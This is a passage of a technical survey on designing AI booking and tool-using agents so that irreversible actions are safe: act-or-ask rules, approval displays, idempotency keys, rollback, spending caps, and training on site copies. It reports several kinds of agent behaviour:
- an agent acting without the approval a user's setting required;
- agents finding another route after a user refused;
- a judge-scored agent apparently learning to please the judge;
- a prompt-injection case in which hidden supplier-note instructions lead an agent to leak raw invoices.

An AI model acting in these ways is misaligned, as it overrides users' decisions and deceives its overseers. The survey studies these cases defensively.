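Records of past runs show what an agent did, but not what would have happened if it had asked first. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, collected the missing outcomes for SURE-Act, a system published in October 2026. They used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for assistants that use tools. At each of 1,036 decision points they cloned the environment and forced the agent to make each available type of move for one turn:

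- ask the user;
- search for information;
- make a reversible change;
- make an irreversible one.

The agent then finished each copy of the task in its usual way. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each scored as

$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$$

Here $s$ is task success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is whether the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation. Liu and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, to 1. A small model, the controller, learned to predict the three quantities for each move and then chose the agent's moves.

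The weights can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose that paying at once has an 80% chance of success, no interaction cost and a 5% chance of being unauthorised, while asking first has a 90% chance of success and an interaction cost of 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, paying scores 0.75 and asking scores 0.70, so the agent pays. With $\eta = 4$, paying drops to 0.60 and the agent asks. The formula also doesn't account for the harm of buying the wrong ticket. If the customer authorised a purchase but the ticket agent chose the wrong date, $r$ would be zero, so the wrong ticket would score no lower than no ticket.

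Keeping the controller in charge for the whole task lowered the agent's score by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore made it hand control back permanently after it proposed the same type of move three times in a row. With that rule, the controller raised scores on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for three sizes of the open model Qwen3. For the first two, the uncertainty range across kinds of task includes zero.

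Unauthorised irreversible actions and other critical errors also became slightly more common with the controller in every evaluation that reported them. The controller chose to ask in only 0.36% of decisions. In each of 24 pairs of cases, the missing fact was available in the environment in one case and known only to the user in the other. The controller preferred to search in both cases of every pair.

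The training data may be part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the process three times, the best move changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Comparing moves from the same state is still a good idea for operators with a practice copy, but they should run each move several times and count the real cost of wrong purchases.

### Matching the precaution to the action

CASEL, also from October 2026, decides how much care to take over each action the agent proposes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe these steps:

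1. Estimate the chance $\hat{p}$ that the action is wrong and the harm $\hat{c}$ it would then do, from 0 to 1. Multiply them to get the risk $\hat{r}$.
2. If the request is too ambiguous, ask the user to clarify it.
3. If the agent's information may be out of date, read it again.
4. List the precautions that suit the action. A sandbox, where the agent can try the action first, requires a reversible change or a dry run. Human approval is for compensable and irreversible actions. Verifying the action, abstaining and acting directly are always available, except that a high risk rules out acting directly.
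5. Choose the option $m$ with the lowest total cost, $\gamma_m \hat{r} + \lambda k(m) + \mu q(m)$.

In the last step, $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that gets past the precaution, $k$ is the amount of computing it needs and $q$ is the burden it places on people. The table applies the paper's standard constants to three actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The harm scores are invented.

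| Action | Harm | Act directly | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Update the client's trip file | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.045 | **0.042** | – |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.087 | – | **0.060** |

A rule based only on the chance of error would treat all three alike.

Zhang and colleagues compared CASEL with simpler rules in a simulation. Except in the first row, every rule had the same precautions available and used the same amount of computing.

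| What decides which actions get extra care | Runs with a serious error | Runs with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets extra care | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Chance of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Harm | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Chance of error × harm | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

CASEL did much better than the rule based on the chance of error alone. But multiplying the chance of error by the harm led to slightly fewer serious errors, so CASEL's advantage is that it sends about 30% fewer actions to a person. When verification was the only precaution, serious errors rose to 15.5%. A version with a risk budget for each run also did worse (11.8%), because once it had used up the budget, it used its precautions on low-risk actions.

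The simulation drew errors at random and did not use a language model. Its figures for how well each precaution works are assumptions, including the figure that human approval stops 96% of errors.

### What current agents ask about

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and some of these settings may have changed since:

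| Agent | How approval worked |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Each permission could be "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | It asked for access, for example to a folder, and users could not withdraw it within a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | It asked before every action that needed permission, and users could not approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Users could not set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking |
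| Codex (coding) | It asked by default, and users could turn on an automatic reviewer for a whole session |

Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude once created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is easy to delete, so by the rule above it was reasonable not to ask. But the user had chosen a setting that appeared to require Claude to ask, and could turn off the exception only by blocking the tool. An operator should tell users which actions the agent may approve on its own, and those actions should not include irreversible ones.

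According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another route after a user denies permission. That is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but if the user objected to making a purchase at all, for example, the agent should not look for another way to pay.

### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a permission request that looks harmless. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

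They had 80 volunteers review such requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

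Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last display, which stated that the file came from raw invoices, may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance.

The best display quotes the user's instructions word for word. It takes the details of the action from a trusted record instead of the agent's own account, and links the consequence to the evidence for it. For a flight, a request might look like this:

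> You asked for "an evening flight next Friday with a checked bag".
> The agent will pay $200 for the 20:00 flight on Friday, December 11, with one checked bag.
> The ticket is non-refundable, so you lose $200 if it is wrong.

A customer who meant December 18 has a good chance of spotting a wrong date if the approval request includes it, but not if the request is just "Approve payment to airline?" If the price or flight changes after the customer approves, the program should ask again.

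These results also change the act-or-ask rule, which assumed that people catch every mistake. Suppose a person catches a share $s$ of wrong purchases and turns down a share $f$ of right ones, each worth $v$. Asking then pays only when

$$s(1-p)L > c + fpv$$

If $v = \$50$ and the study's rates serve as a rough stand-in, the agent should act without asking when its chance of being right exceeds about 93% with the short description or 94% with the best display, instead of 99%. An agent that is right 80% of the time should still ask, which saves about $13 per booking with the short description and $23 with the best display.

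CASEL also switches to verification if 24% of errors get past the person instead of 4%. For the ticket, its formula then gives verification a slightly lower penalty (0.087) than approval (0.092).

A program can also block some requests before anyone sees them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracked where each file's contents came from. It cut successful attacks on one agent from 52 out of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The monitor blocked cases it couldn't classify, but an operator could send those to a person instead.

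### People who approve without reading

In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). A user asked to approve "python3 setup.py", for example, can't tell from the prompt what the script will do to their files.

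*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

Each unnecessary question also makes people less likely to read the next one, an effect that $c$ does not include. If too many prompts lowered the share of wrong tickets a customer catches from 76% to 45%, the loss would rise by about $12 per booking. The ticket agent should therefore search and compare flights without asking, then ask once before it pays. Narrow permissions, such as "only send emails to addresses at this company", also reduce the number of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the system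 made them easy to set.

An operator can test whether human reviewers catch an agent's wrong proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting wrong proposals that the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. The number planted matters, because a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing almost 10% of real ones.

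### Whether the model's confidence is accurate enough

The rule needs a value for $p$, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. For a non-refundable ticket, small errors in that estimate are expensive. If the model reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, the agent skips a question that would have cost $2 and loses $10 on average.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could use their stated confidence to choose between moves. Confidence alone did worse, by 0.011 points, than always making whichever type of move turned out best for each set of tasks. A version that also took costs into account did better than that baseline by 0.002, but perfect choices would have gained 0.111. The models were small, so larger ones may do better. The test measured whether confidence leads to good choices rather than how often a stated 99% is right.

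An operator can check whether the agent's stated confidence is accurate by comparing it with results in a practice copy of the booking system. To be 95% sure that the agent is right more than 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the operator needs 299 test bookings at that confidence with no mistakes, or 473 with one. The test bookings should resemble real ones and include vague requests such as "next Friday", which the agent may misread while reporting full confidence.

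The program can also use past results to correct the model's confidence figures. If bookings with a stated confidence of 99% turn out right 95% of the time, the program should use 95%. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a correction of this kind lowered the share of runs with a serious error from 8.2% to 7.0%, but it relied on 40,000 actions with known outcomes. An operator without enough data to support a figure above the threshold should have the agent ask a person before every non-refundable purchase, however confident the model is.

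## Designing tools so that mistakes and repeated requests do less harm

Even after a customer has approved the right ticket, the agent can buy it twice. Its program sends the payment request, the airline charges the card and issues the ticket, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the program sends the request again, the customer may end up with two $200 tickets. If one payment in a hundred loses its confirmation this way and the program always resends, duplicates cost an average of $2 per booking, as much as having a person check every purchase.

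### Labelling a purchase so that the server recognises a repeat

An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request. For the ticket, it works like this:

1. Before paying, the agent's program creates a label for this purchase, such as "trip-4821-outbound", and saves it.
2. It sends the payment request with the label attached.
3. The airline's server looks up the label and finds nothing. It charges the card, issues the ticket, and stores the label with the confirmation.
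4. The connection drops before the confirmation reaches the program.
5. The program sends the same request with the same label.
6. The server finds the label and returns the stored confirmation without charging the card again.

This also works if the original request was only slow. The server carries out whichever copy arrives first and replies to the other with the recorded result. But the airline has to build this into its booking system, and an agent that clicks through an ordinary web page usually can't attach a key.

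Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much keys help. Nine models worked with simulated services for payments, email, social media and other tasks, while a program injected network faults. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because before retrying, they checked whether it had gone through. When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, since no error message prompted the agent to check.

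At first, only the payment service and one social media site accepted keys. Li then added them to every action that could create a duplicate. The table shows how often four of the models caused one:

| Fault | Keys on a few actions | Keys on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeds, but the reply is lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action succeeds, but the server reports an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request arrives after the agent has given up on it | 61% | 9% |
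| The server completes half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Every run in the table had a fault, so these rates don't represent everyday use. When the models could attach a key, they did so in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". When agents retried late requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate.

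### Why checking the order list is not enough

Li also proves that checking can't replace keys unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take to arrive. Suppose a payment request times out. It may be lost, or it may reach the airline ten minutes later, and until then the order list looks the same in both cases. An agent that always completes the purchase when a request is lost must eventually pay again, so it can pay twice when the request is only delayed.

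If a request takes at most $\Delta$ to arrive and a new order takes at most $\lambda$ to appear in the list, the agent can rely on a check made $\Delta + \lambda$ after sending the request. The agents in the study often waited only $\lambda$. For example, the simulated mail service took 120 seconds to list a sent message. If the request arrived after 90 seconds, the message appeared after 210 seconds, so an agent that checked after 120 seconds found nothing and sent the message again.

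When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program that assumed delays would last at most two minutes got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a maximum of one hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and runs took 50 minutes on average. When a program automatically attached a key to every action, 94% of runs gave the right result, and runs took a minute and a half.

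An order list that updates late can be worse than no list. The strong models caused duplicates in about 30% of runs when they could check a list, but in 13% when they couldn't, because they then usually asked a person. Software libraries that automatically resend failed requests also do harm, because they hide the failure from the model. They lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An operator should turn off these automatic retries for any action without a key.

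### What a key does not catch

A key prevents a duplicate only if the retry uses the same one. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate it from the details of the action:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action}, \text{details}, \text{time period})$$

The hash function turns these into a short fingerprint. Their program calculates the key once and reuses it, which is safe. If a program recalculated the key for each retry, a purchase at 10:59 and a retry at 11:01 could fall in different time periods and get different keys. The key would also change if a replacement agent made the retry, or if the fare had risen by a dollar. The formula can also give the same key to requests that should stay separate, such as purchases of two identical gift cards within the same period.

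Restarting the whole task can also cause duplicate purchases. If the agent returns to a checkpoint from before the purchase and tries again, it may create a new key, and the server will treat the payment as a new order. If the agent makes three attempts in parallel, each with its own key, it can buy three tickets. The operator should create one key for each purchase the customer wants, rather than for each attempt, and store it where a rollback won't change it.

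A key also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong ticket. If the agent chose the wrong Friday, the key only keeps repeated requests from buying more tickets for that date.

### Postponing the irreversible step

Many services can split an irreversible action in two, so that the agent does most of the work before anything becomes final.

| Design | How it works | Who has to provide it | What it costs |
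|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares an email or order, and a person or program releases it | The service, or the operator's own program | An extra step |
| Dry run | The server checks a request without carrying it out | The service | An extra request |
| Reservation that expires | The airline holds the seat and fare, and releases them if nobody pays | The airline | Sometimes a fee, and other buyers can't have the seat |
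| Authorisation before capture | The bank sets money aside, and the seller later collects ("captures") or releases it | The seller and its payment company | The customer can't spend the money in the meantime, and the authorisation expires |
| Delayed sending | The program holds a message for a set time, during which somebody can cancel it | The email service or the operator | The message arrives later |
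| Deletion with a recovery period | The service hides the data and erases it later | Whoever stores the data | Storage, and private data stays around longer |

A dry run catches only the errors the server checks for. It may reject an expired card, but it will accept a valid booking for the wrong date.

A reservation can be worth paying for. Suppose the customer from the earlier example, who needs a flight only if a meeting goes ahead, will find out tomorrow and the chance that it goes ahead is 80%. With the same ticket values and overnight fare rise as before, buying now is worth nothing on average, waiting is worth $28, and reserving is worth $35 after the fee if the airline holds the fare until tomorrow for $5. A reservation may also provide a booking number before payment, which the agent can use to plan the rest of the trip.

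Authorisation protects the customer only if the seller hasn't made its own irreversible purchase. A travel agency can authorise the customer's card, inspect the booking and then capture the money. But if the agency's agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket from the airline, releasing the authorisation leaves the agency with the loss.

The operator can add its own delay to outgoing messages. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The system makes the refundable bookings immediately but holds the email until all three succeed. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email. In a test with 1,000 emails, the system blocked all 500 invalid ones and sent all 500 valid ones. That result depends on someone having correctly labelled sending an email as irreversible.

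In simulated retail tasks with a fault in 30% of tool calls, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, and most of the other alternatives completed at most two. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore that it can hold back irreversible actions.

Holding actions until the end also allows a program to check them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a password-like key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a team channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key. The system described in the paper queues outgoing actions and traces where their contents came from before releasing anything. It stopped all 45 risky workflows in the paper's tests, while checks adapted from existing defences stopped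 14. After releasing a message, though, the system can only try to make up for the harm.

### Undoing a chain of bookings

A trip usually takes several bookings from different companies, and no one company can cancel them all. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such cases in 1987, which they called a saga. Each step $T_i$ takes effect immediately and has a compensating action $C_i$, such as a cancellation. If step $j$ fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

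$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agent first books the outbound flight, then a Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the return flight. If the return flight has sold out, the program cancels the other four bookings in reverse order. If the hotels charge nothing, the train ticket is a non-refundable $30 and the outbound flight costs $60 to cancel, the customer loses $90 and has no trip.

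Steps that are likely to fail should come early, and steps that nobody can compensate for should come last. If the agent books both flights first, it discovers the problem before buying the train ticket and loses only $60. If the airline lets it reserve both flights before paying for either, the agent loses nothing.

Compensation can fail too. A cancellation request may time out, so it needs its own idempotency key. The program also has to save every booking number and cancellation deadline where a crash won't erase them. Chang and Geng's system keeps a permanent log of completed actions for this purpose, because a model's own memory isn't enough. In one of their examples, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport after a 1:00 pm traffic alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A booking agent that replans this way could forget that it has already paid for a hotel.

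They experimented on scheduling problems of this kind, made no real bookings and reported no success rates. Kang and colleagues tested an adaptation of SagaLLM's compensation method on simulated service desks. Average scores rose in only 7 of 18 combinations of agent and service desk. On airline tasks, the four weaker agents gained 0.03 to 0.11 points and the two stronger ones lost 0.03 and 0.09. On retail tasks, five of the six agents did worse. Because the test used a simplified version, it is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, but it does show that adding compensation to an agent doesn't guarantee better results.

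### Undoing and retrying within one system

Undo works much better when the operator controls everything that changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. It allows a change only if it has a way to undo that change. For example, it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also tries commands as dry runs where possible.

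Before each repair, the system records the current state and scores how serious the fault is:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service guarantees, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are weights. The agent then runs up to 20 commands. If $\mu$ is no higher than before, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it undoes them in reverse order, and the agent can try another repair.

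They compared three versions on 13 problems in an emulated cloud, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 s |
| Retry without undoing the last attempt | 3 | 1,222 s |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 s |

Retrying helped very little until the agent could return to a clean state. A difference of six is hard to attribute to chance, even with only thirteen problems. On a second benchmark, eight of the solved problems were faults that disappeared when the agent restarted the failed components, but real faults often survive a restart.

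The guarantee that a failed repair leaves things no worse doesn't cover harm done before the system is restored. In one example from the paper, a bad update raises the score from 15 to 30 before the system restores it to 15. If a customer tried to book a flight during those minutes and got an error, restoring the servers doesn't bring that customer back. The guarantee also assumes that no other program changes the system at the same time.

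There is little independent evidence from real use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that every report of such agents in production came from the company that built the agent.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis. Its agent works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If a check fails, the system discards that cycle's files and its record in the agent's memory, then tries again. On 104 tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, Qwen3.5. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was smaller (74.2% to 77.4%) and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61.

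On the environmental tasks, the system scored 90.0% when it discarded failed steps and 78.3% when they stayed in the files and memory. But analysing data files has no external effects, so the system never had to cancel a booking or correct an email.

### Why outside effects remain the weakest part

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. It finds that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

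When agents act on stored information, external effects are harder to put right, because one wrong record can lead to many actions. Suppose an agent has stored the wrong home airport for a customer and buys three tickets over a month before anyone notices. Correcting the record is quick, but it doesn't cancel the tickets. To find them, the operator needs a log that links each purchase to the stored information the agent used. Ding and colleagues argue that external commitments require such a log. Even with one, the airline decides what it will refund.

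A better model can't change the airline's terms. Zhai and colleagues say the only way to lower the cost of undoing is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end. The operator's software also can't make two outside companies act together. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that if their system releases two irreversible actions and the second fails, the first stays in effect.

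### Limiting what one mistake can cost

The operator can limit how much damage an action does even when nobody can undo it. In the PocketOS deletion, a token meant for managing web domains could also delete storage. A booking agent's credentials should let it search and reserve but not pay. A separate program can hold the payment credentials and use them only after the required checks.

A spending cap limits the loss if those checks fail. An agent with a limit of $220 per purchase can still buy the $200 ticket ten times, but with a limit of $220 for the whole task it can buy it only once. Under the whole-task limit, three parallel attempts that would have spent $600 can spend only $200. The bank or payment company should enforce the cap and deduct each payment as it approves it. If each attempt checks the balance before paying, two of them can read $220 at the same moment and both buy the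 ticket.

A cap doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right ticket, and if the agent buys the wrong one, the cap prevents it from buying the right one unless the customer raises the limit.

With a signed purchase permission, the customer approves specific terms, such as "one evening flight on December 11, up to $220", and a device the customer controls digitally signs them. The seller or payment company checks the signature before taking the money. If the agent changes the date or the price limit, the signature no longer matches. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, calls these permissions "mandates". Customers sign the exact basket if they are present for the purchase, or sign the limits in advance if they want the agent to buy later.

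If the payment company accepts each permission only once, it also catches a duplicate that arrives with a new idempotency key. The permission should contain the actual date rather than the customer's words "next Friday", which the agent could misread. The seller also has to compare the order with the permission's terms, because a valid signature shows only that the customer agreed to them.

### Which design suits which action

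| Action | Recommended design |
|---|---|
| Search for flights or read a page | Let the agent retry freely |
| Change a file or record on the operator's own system | Save the earlier version, check the result, and undo before retrying |
| Delete data | Move it to a recovery area that the agent's credentials can't empty |
| Send an email | Hold it until the whole task passes its checks, then send it with one key per message |
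| Buy a refundable ticket | Use one key per intended purchase, and save the booking number and cancellation deadline |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Reserve it if possible, have the customer approve the details, then pay with one key and a single-use permission |
| Book several parts of a trip | Reserve everything first, prepare a cancellation for each part, and pay for non-refundable parts last |
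| Pay on a site that doesn't accept keys | Cap spending for the whole task, click once, and if no confirmation arrives, ask a person instead of clicking again |

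## Training on practice copies so that fewer attempts are needed

Spending caps and single-use permissions limit the loss from a wrong ticket, and training can make wrong tickets rarer. If training raised the ticket agent's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the average loss on a live purchase would fall from $40 to $10. The training takes thousands of attempts, many of them wrong, but the agent can make them all in a practice copy before any customer is involved.

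The usual method is reinforcement learning. A program runs the agent many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. The operator needs a model whose weights it can change, which usually means one with downloadable weights.

### One update, step by step

A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with each other:

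1. The program resets the copy and starts several attempts at one booking from the same state.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, with 1 for the right ticket and 0 for anything else.
3. The program works out how far each score is above or below the group's average.
4. It makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, give the formula for step 3. If attempt $i$ has score $r_i$, its "advantage" is

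$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of five attempts buy the right ticket. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets $+0.5$ and the failure gets $-2$.

A simplified agent that makes only one choice, between the right date and a wrong one, shows the effect of these numbers. A single parameter $z$ sets its chance of choosing the right date, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $p = 0.8$, $z$ is 1.39. Each success gives $z$ an upward push of $0.5 \times (1-p) = 0.1$. The failure gives it an upward push of $2 \times p = 1.6$, because making the wrong date less likely makes the right one more likely. The average push over the five attempts is $(4 \times 0.1 + 1.6)/5 = 0.4$. With a step size of 0.1, $z$ rises by 0.04 and $p$ rises from 80% to 80.6%. Real training does this for every word the model wrote in every attempt, and repeats it for many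 bookings.

If all five attempts get the same score, as when the agent misreads "next Friday" every time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore look for tasks where the agent succeeds about as often as it fails, and generate harder variations of them.

On a live site, the agent would buy five $200 tickets in those five attempts, and 1,000 such groups of attempts would cost $1 million. In a copy, the attempts take computing time, which fast snapshots keep low. Dong and colleagues started up to 64 attempts from one saved state in about 0.6 to 5 milliseconds each.

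### Practising on copies of real websites

*WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 resettable copies of real websites, which 57 contributors built with coding agents in about five months. The copies include 448 booking and purchasing tasks. The project trained a small model (4 billion parameters) in the copies with GRPO and compared the result with *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trained the same starting model with the same method on live websites.

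| Training | WebVoyager (live sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | WebArena (replicas) | WebHarbor's own test (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| On live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| In copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Training on the copies worked at least as well as training on the live sites. The size of the lead on live benchmarks is uncertain, because the live results in the first two rows come from OpenWebRL's earlier runs and websites change.

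Training in copies added more than 20 points on live sites but hardly anything in the last two columns (about six tasks out of 226 and three out of 306). During training, a model scored each attempt by its final answer. Models also judged the live benchmarks, but programs that can check the site's records scored the other two. When an AI judge scored WebHarbor's own test, the gain grew from 0.9 to 6 points. The agent may partly have learned to give answers that a judge accepts. For a ticket agent, the training score should come from the airline's order record in the copy, never from the agent's report.

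In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) use the copied site's database to score attempts. Their coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots in about 83 minutes for $3.60, then writes tasks, each with a program to check attempts. They trained two small models to imitate only the attempts that passed. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, one model's successes rose from 13 to 23 and the other's from 5 to 21.

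The low-cost practice copies have several faults. The coding agent failed on 39 of 136 sites. In a sample that people checked by hand, the checking program was right only 76% of the time. Most of its errors occurred because some resets filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. The checking tools also leave out payments, so an operator would have to add them before training an agent to buy anything.

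*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the rebuilding of 244 sites. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,856 recorded attempts raised its score on one set of WebArena tasks by 13 points.

### Pairing failures with successes

Imitating successful attempts throws the failures away, although in the example above the one failure pushed $z$ four times as hard as the four successes together. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. It takes a better action $a^w$ and a worse one $a^l$ from the same situation $h$ and lowers this loss:

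$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for an action, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how much the loss changes when the probabilities change. Suppose the model opens the fare conditions with probability 0.5 and pays at once with probability 0.3, and opening the conditions turned out better. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.44 (with $\beta = 1$).

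*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used tree search to produce training data for an agent that booked tables on OpenTable, a live restaurant site. The search tried several actions on a page and followed them to the end of the task. It scored each action by combining the final results with a model's ranking of the options. The agent then trained on pairs of actions with clearly different scores.

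| Training of Llama 3 70B | One attempt, no search | With search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | – |
| Imitating 600 successful attempts | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Adding pairs of whole attempts | 71.8% | – |
| Adding pairs of single actions from the search | 81.7% | 95.4% |

With the last kind of training, the agent was nearly as reliable in a single attempt as the imitation-trained agent had been with a live search. Operators want this because the search happens during training, before the customer arrives.

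But Putta and colleagues ran their search on the real site. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent had clicked "complete reservation". The first round of training used 600 such attempts, so unless something stopped those clicks from reaching the restaurants, the agent made hundreds of reservations that nobody planned to use. The paper doesn't say whether anyone cancelled them, but it warns that an agent's mistakes while searching may be hard to reverse, especially with emails, payments and official filings. An operator repeating this today should use a copy of the site.

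### Teaching an agent to go back

In a simulated shop called WebShop, early versions of Agent Q nearly always picked an item from the first page of results. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced this to the training data. Only 0.1% of actions in human demonstrations for the same shop were "next page", "back" or "home", because the demonstrations show the direct route to an item and leave out the browsing. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this because the agents almost never tried these actions, so they never learned that the actions helped.

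The method, SAFARI, first has a stronger model (GPT-4o) do the tasks while recording its history as a tree. Each branch has a note, such as "no matching items", and the model can return to an earlier branch and start another. This alone raised GPT-4o's average reward in the shop from 0.58 to 0.71. The smaller model then learns to imitate the successful attempts, including the backtracking.

The second stage teaches the small model when a detour is worthwhile. From the same point in a task, the program tries one action from the small model and one from GPT-4o's record. It runs the task to the end several times after each action and compares the average rewards. If the gap is large enough, the two actions become a DPO pair. With Llama as the underlying model, this stage raised the reward from 0.63 to 0.72, while the best competing method reached 0.70. With Mistral, SAFARI again scored 0.72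 and that competing method scored 0.63.

| Tasks, grouped by the competing method's score | Competing method | SAFARI | SAFARI's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 5.0 |
| 74 medium | 0.65 | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| 44 hard | 0.23 | 0.45 | 6.2 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that exploring helps most on hard tasks and slightly hurts performance on easy ones, but the way the tasks were grouped exaggerates this pattern. Tasks counted as "easy" if the competing method got a perfect score, so any other method could only tie or do worse on them, while on "hard" tasks it could do little but improve. The increase in steps is better evidence that the agent explores more when a task requires it.

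The rewards also include partial credit for buying something close to what the customer wanted. SAFARI earned full credit on only 88 of the 198 tasks. When GPT-4o is about to run out of steps, the method lets it go back to a second-best item, such as a shoe over the price limit, and buy it for partial credit. A real customer would have to send the shoe back. Before using this method for purchases, an operator should score buying the wrong item below buying nothing.

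### Learning from what other actions would have done

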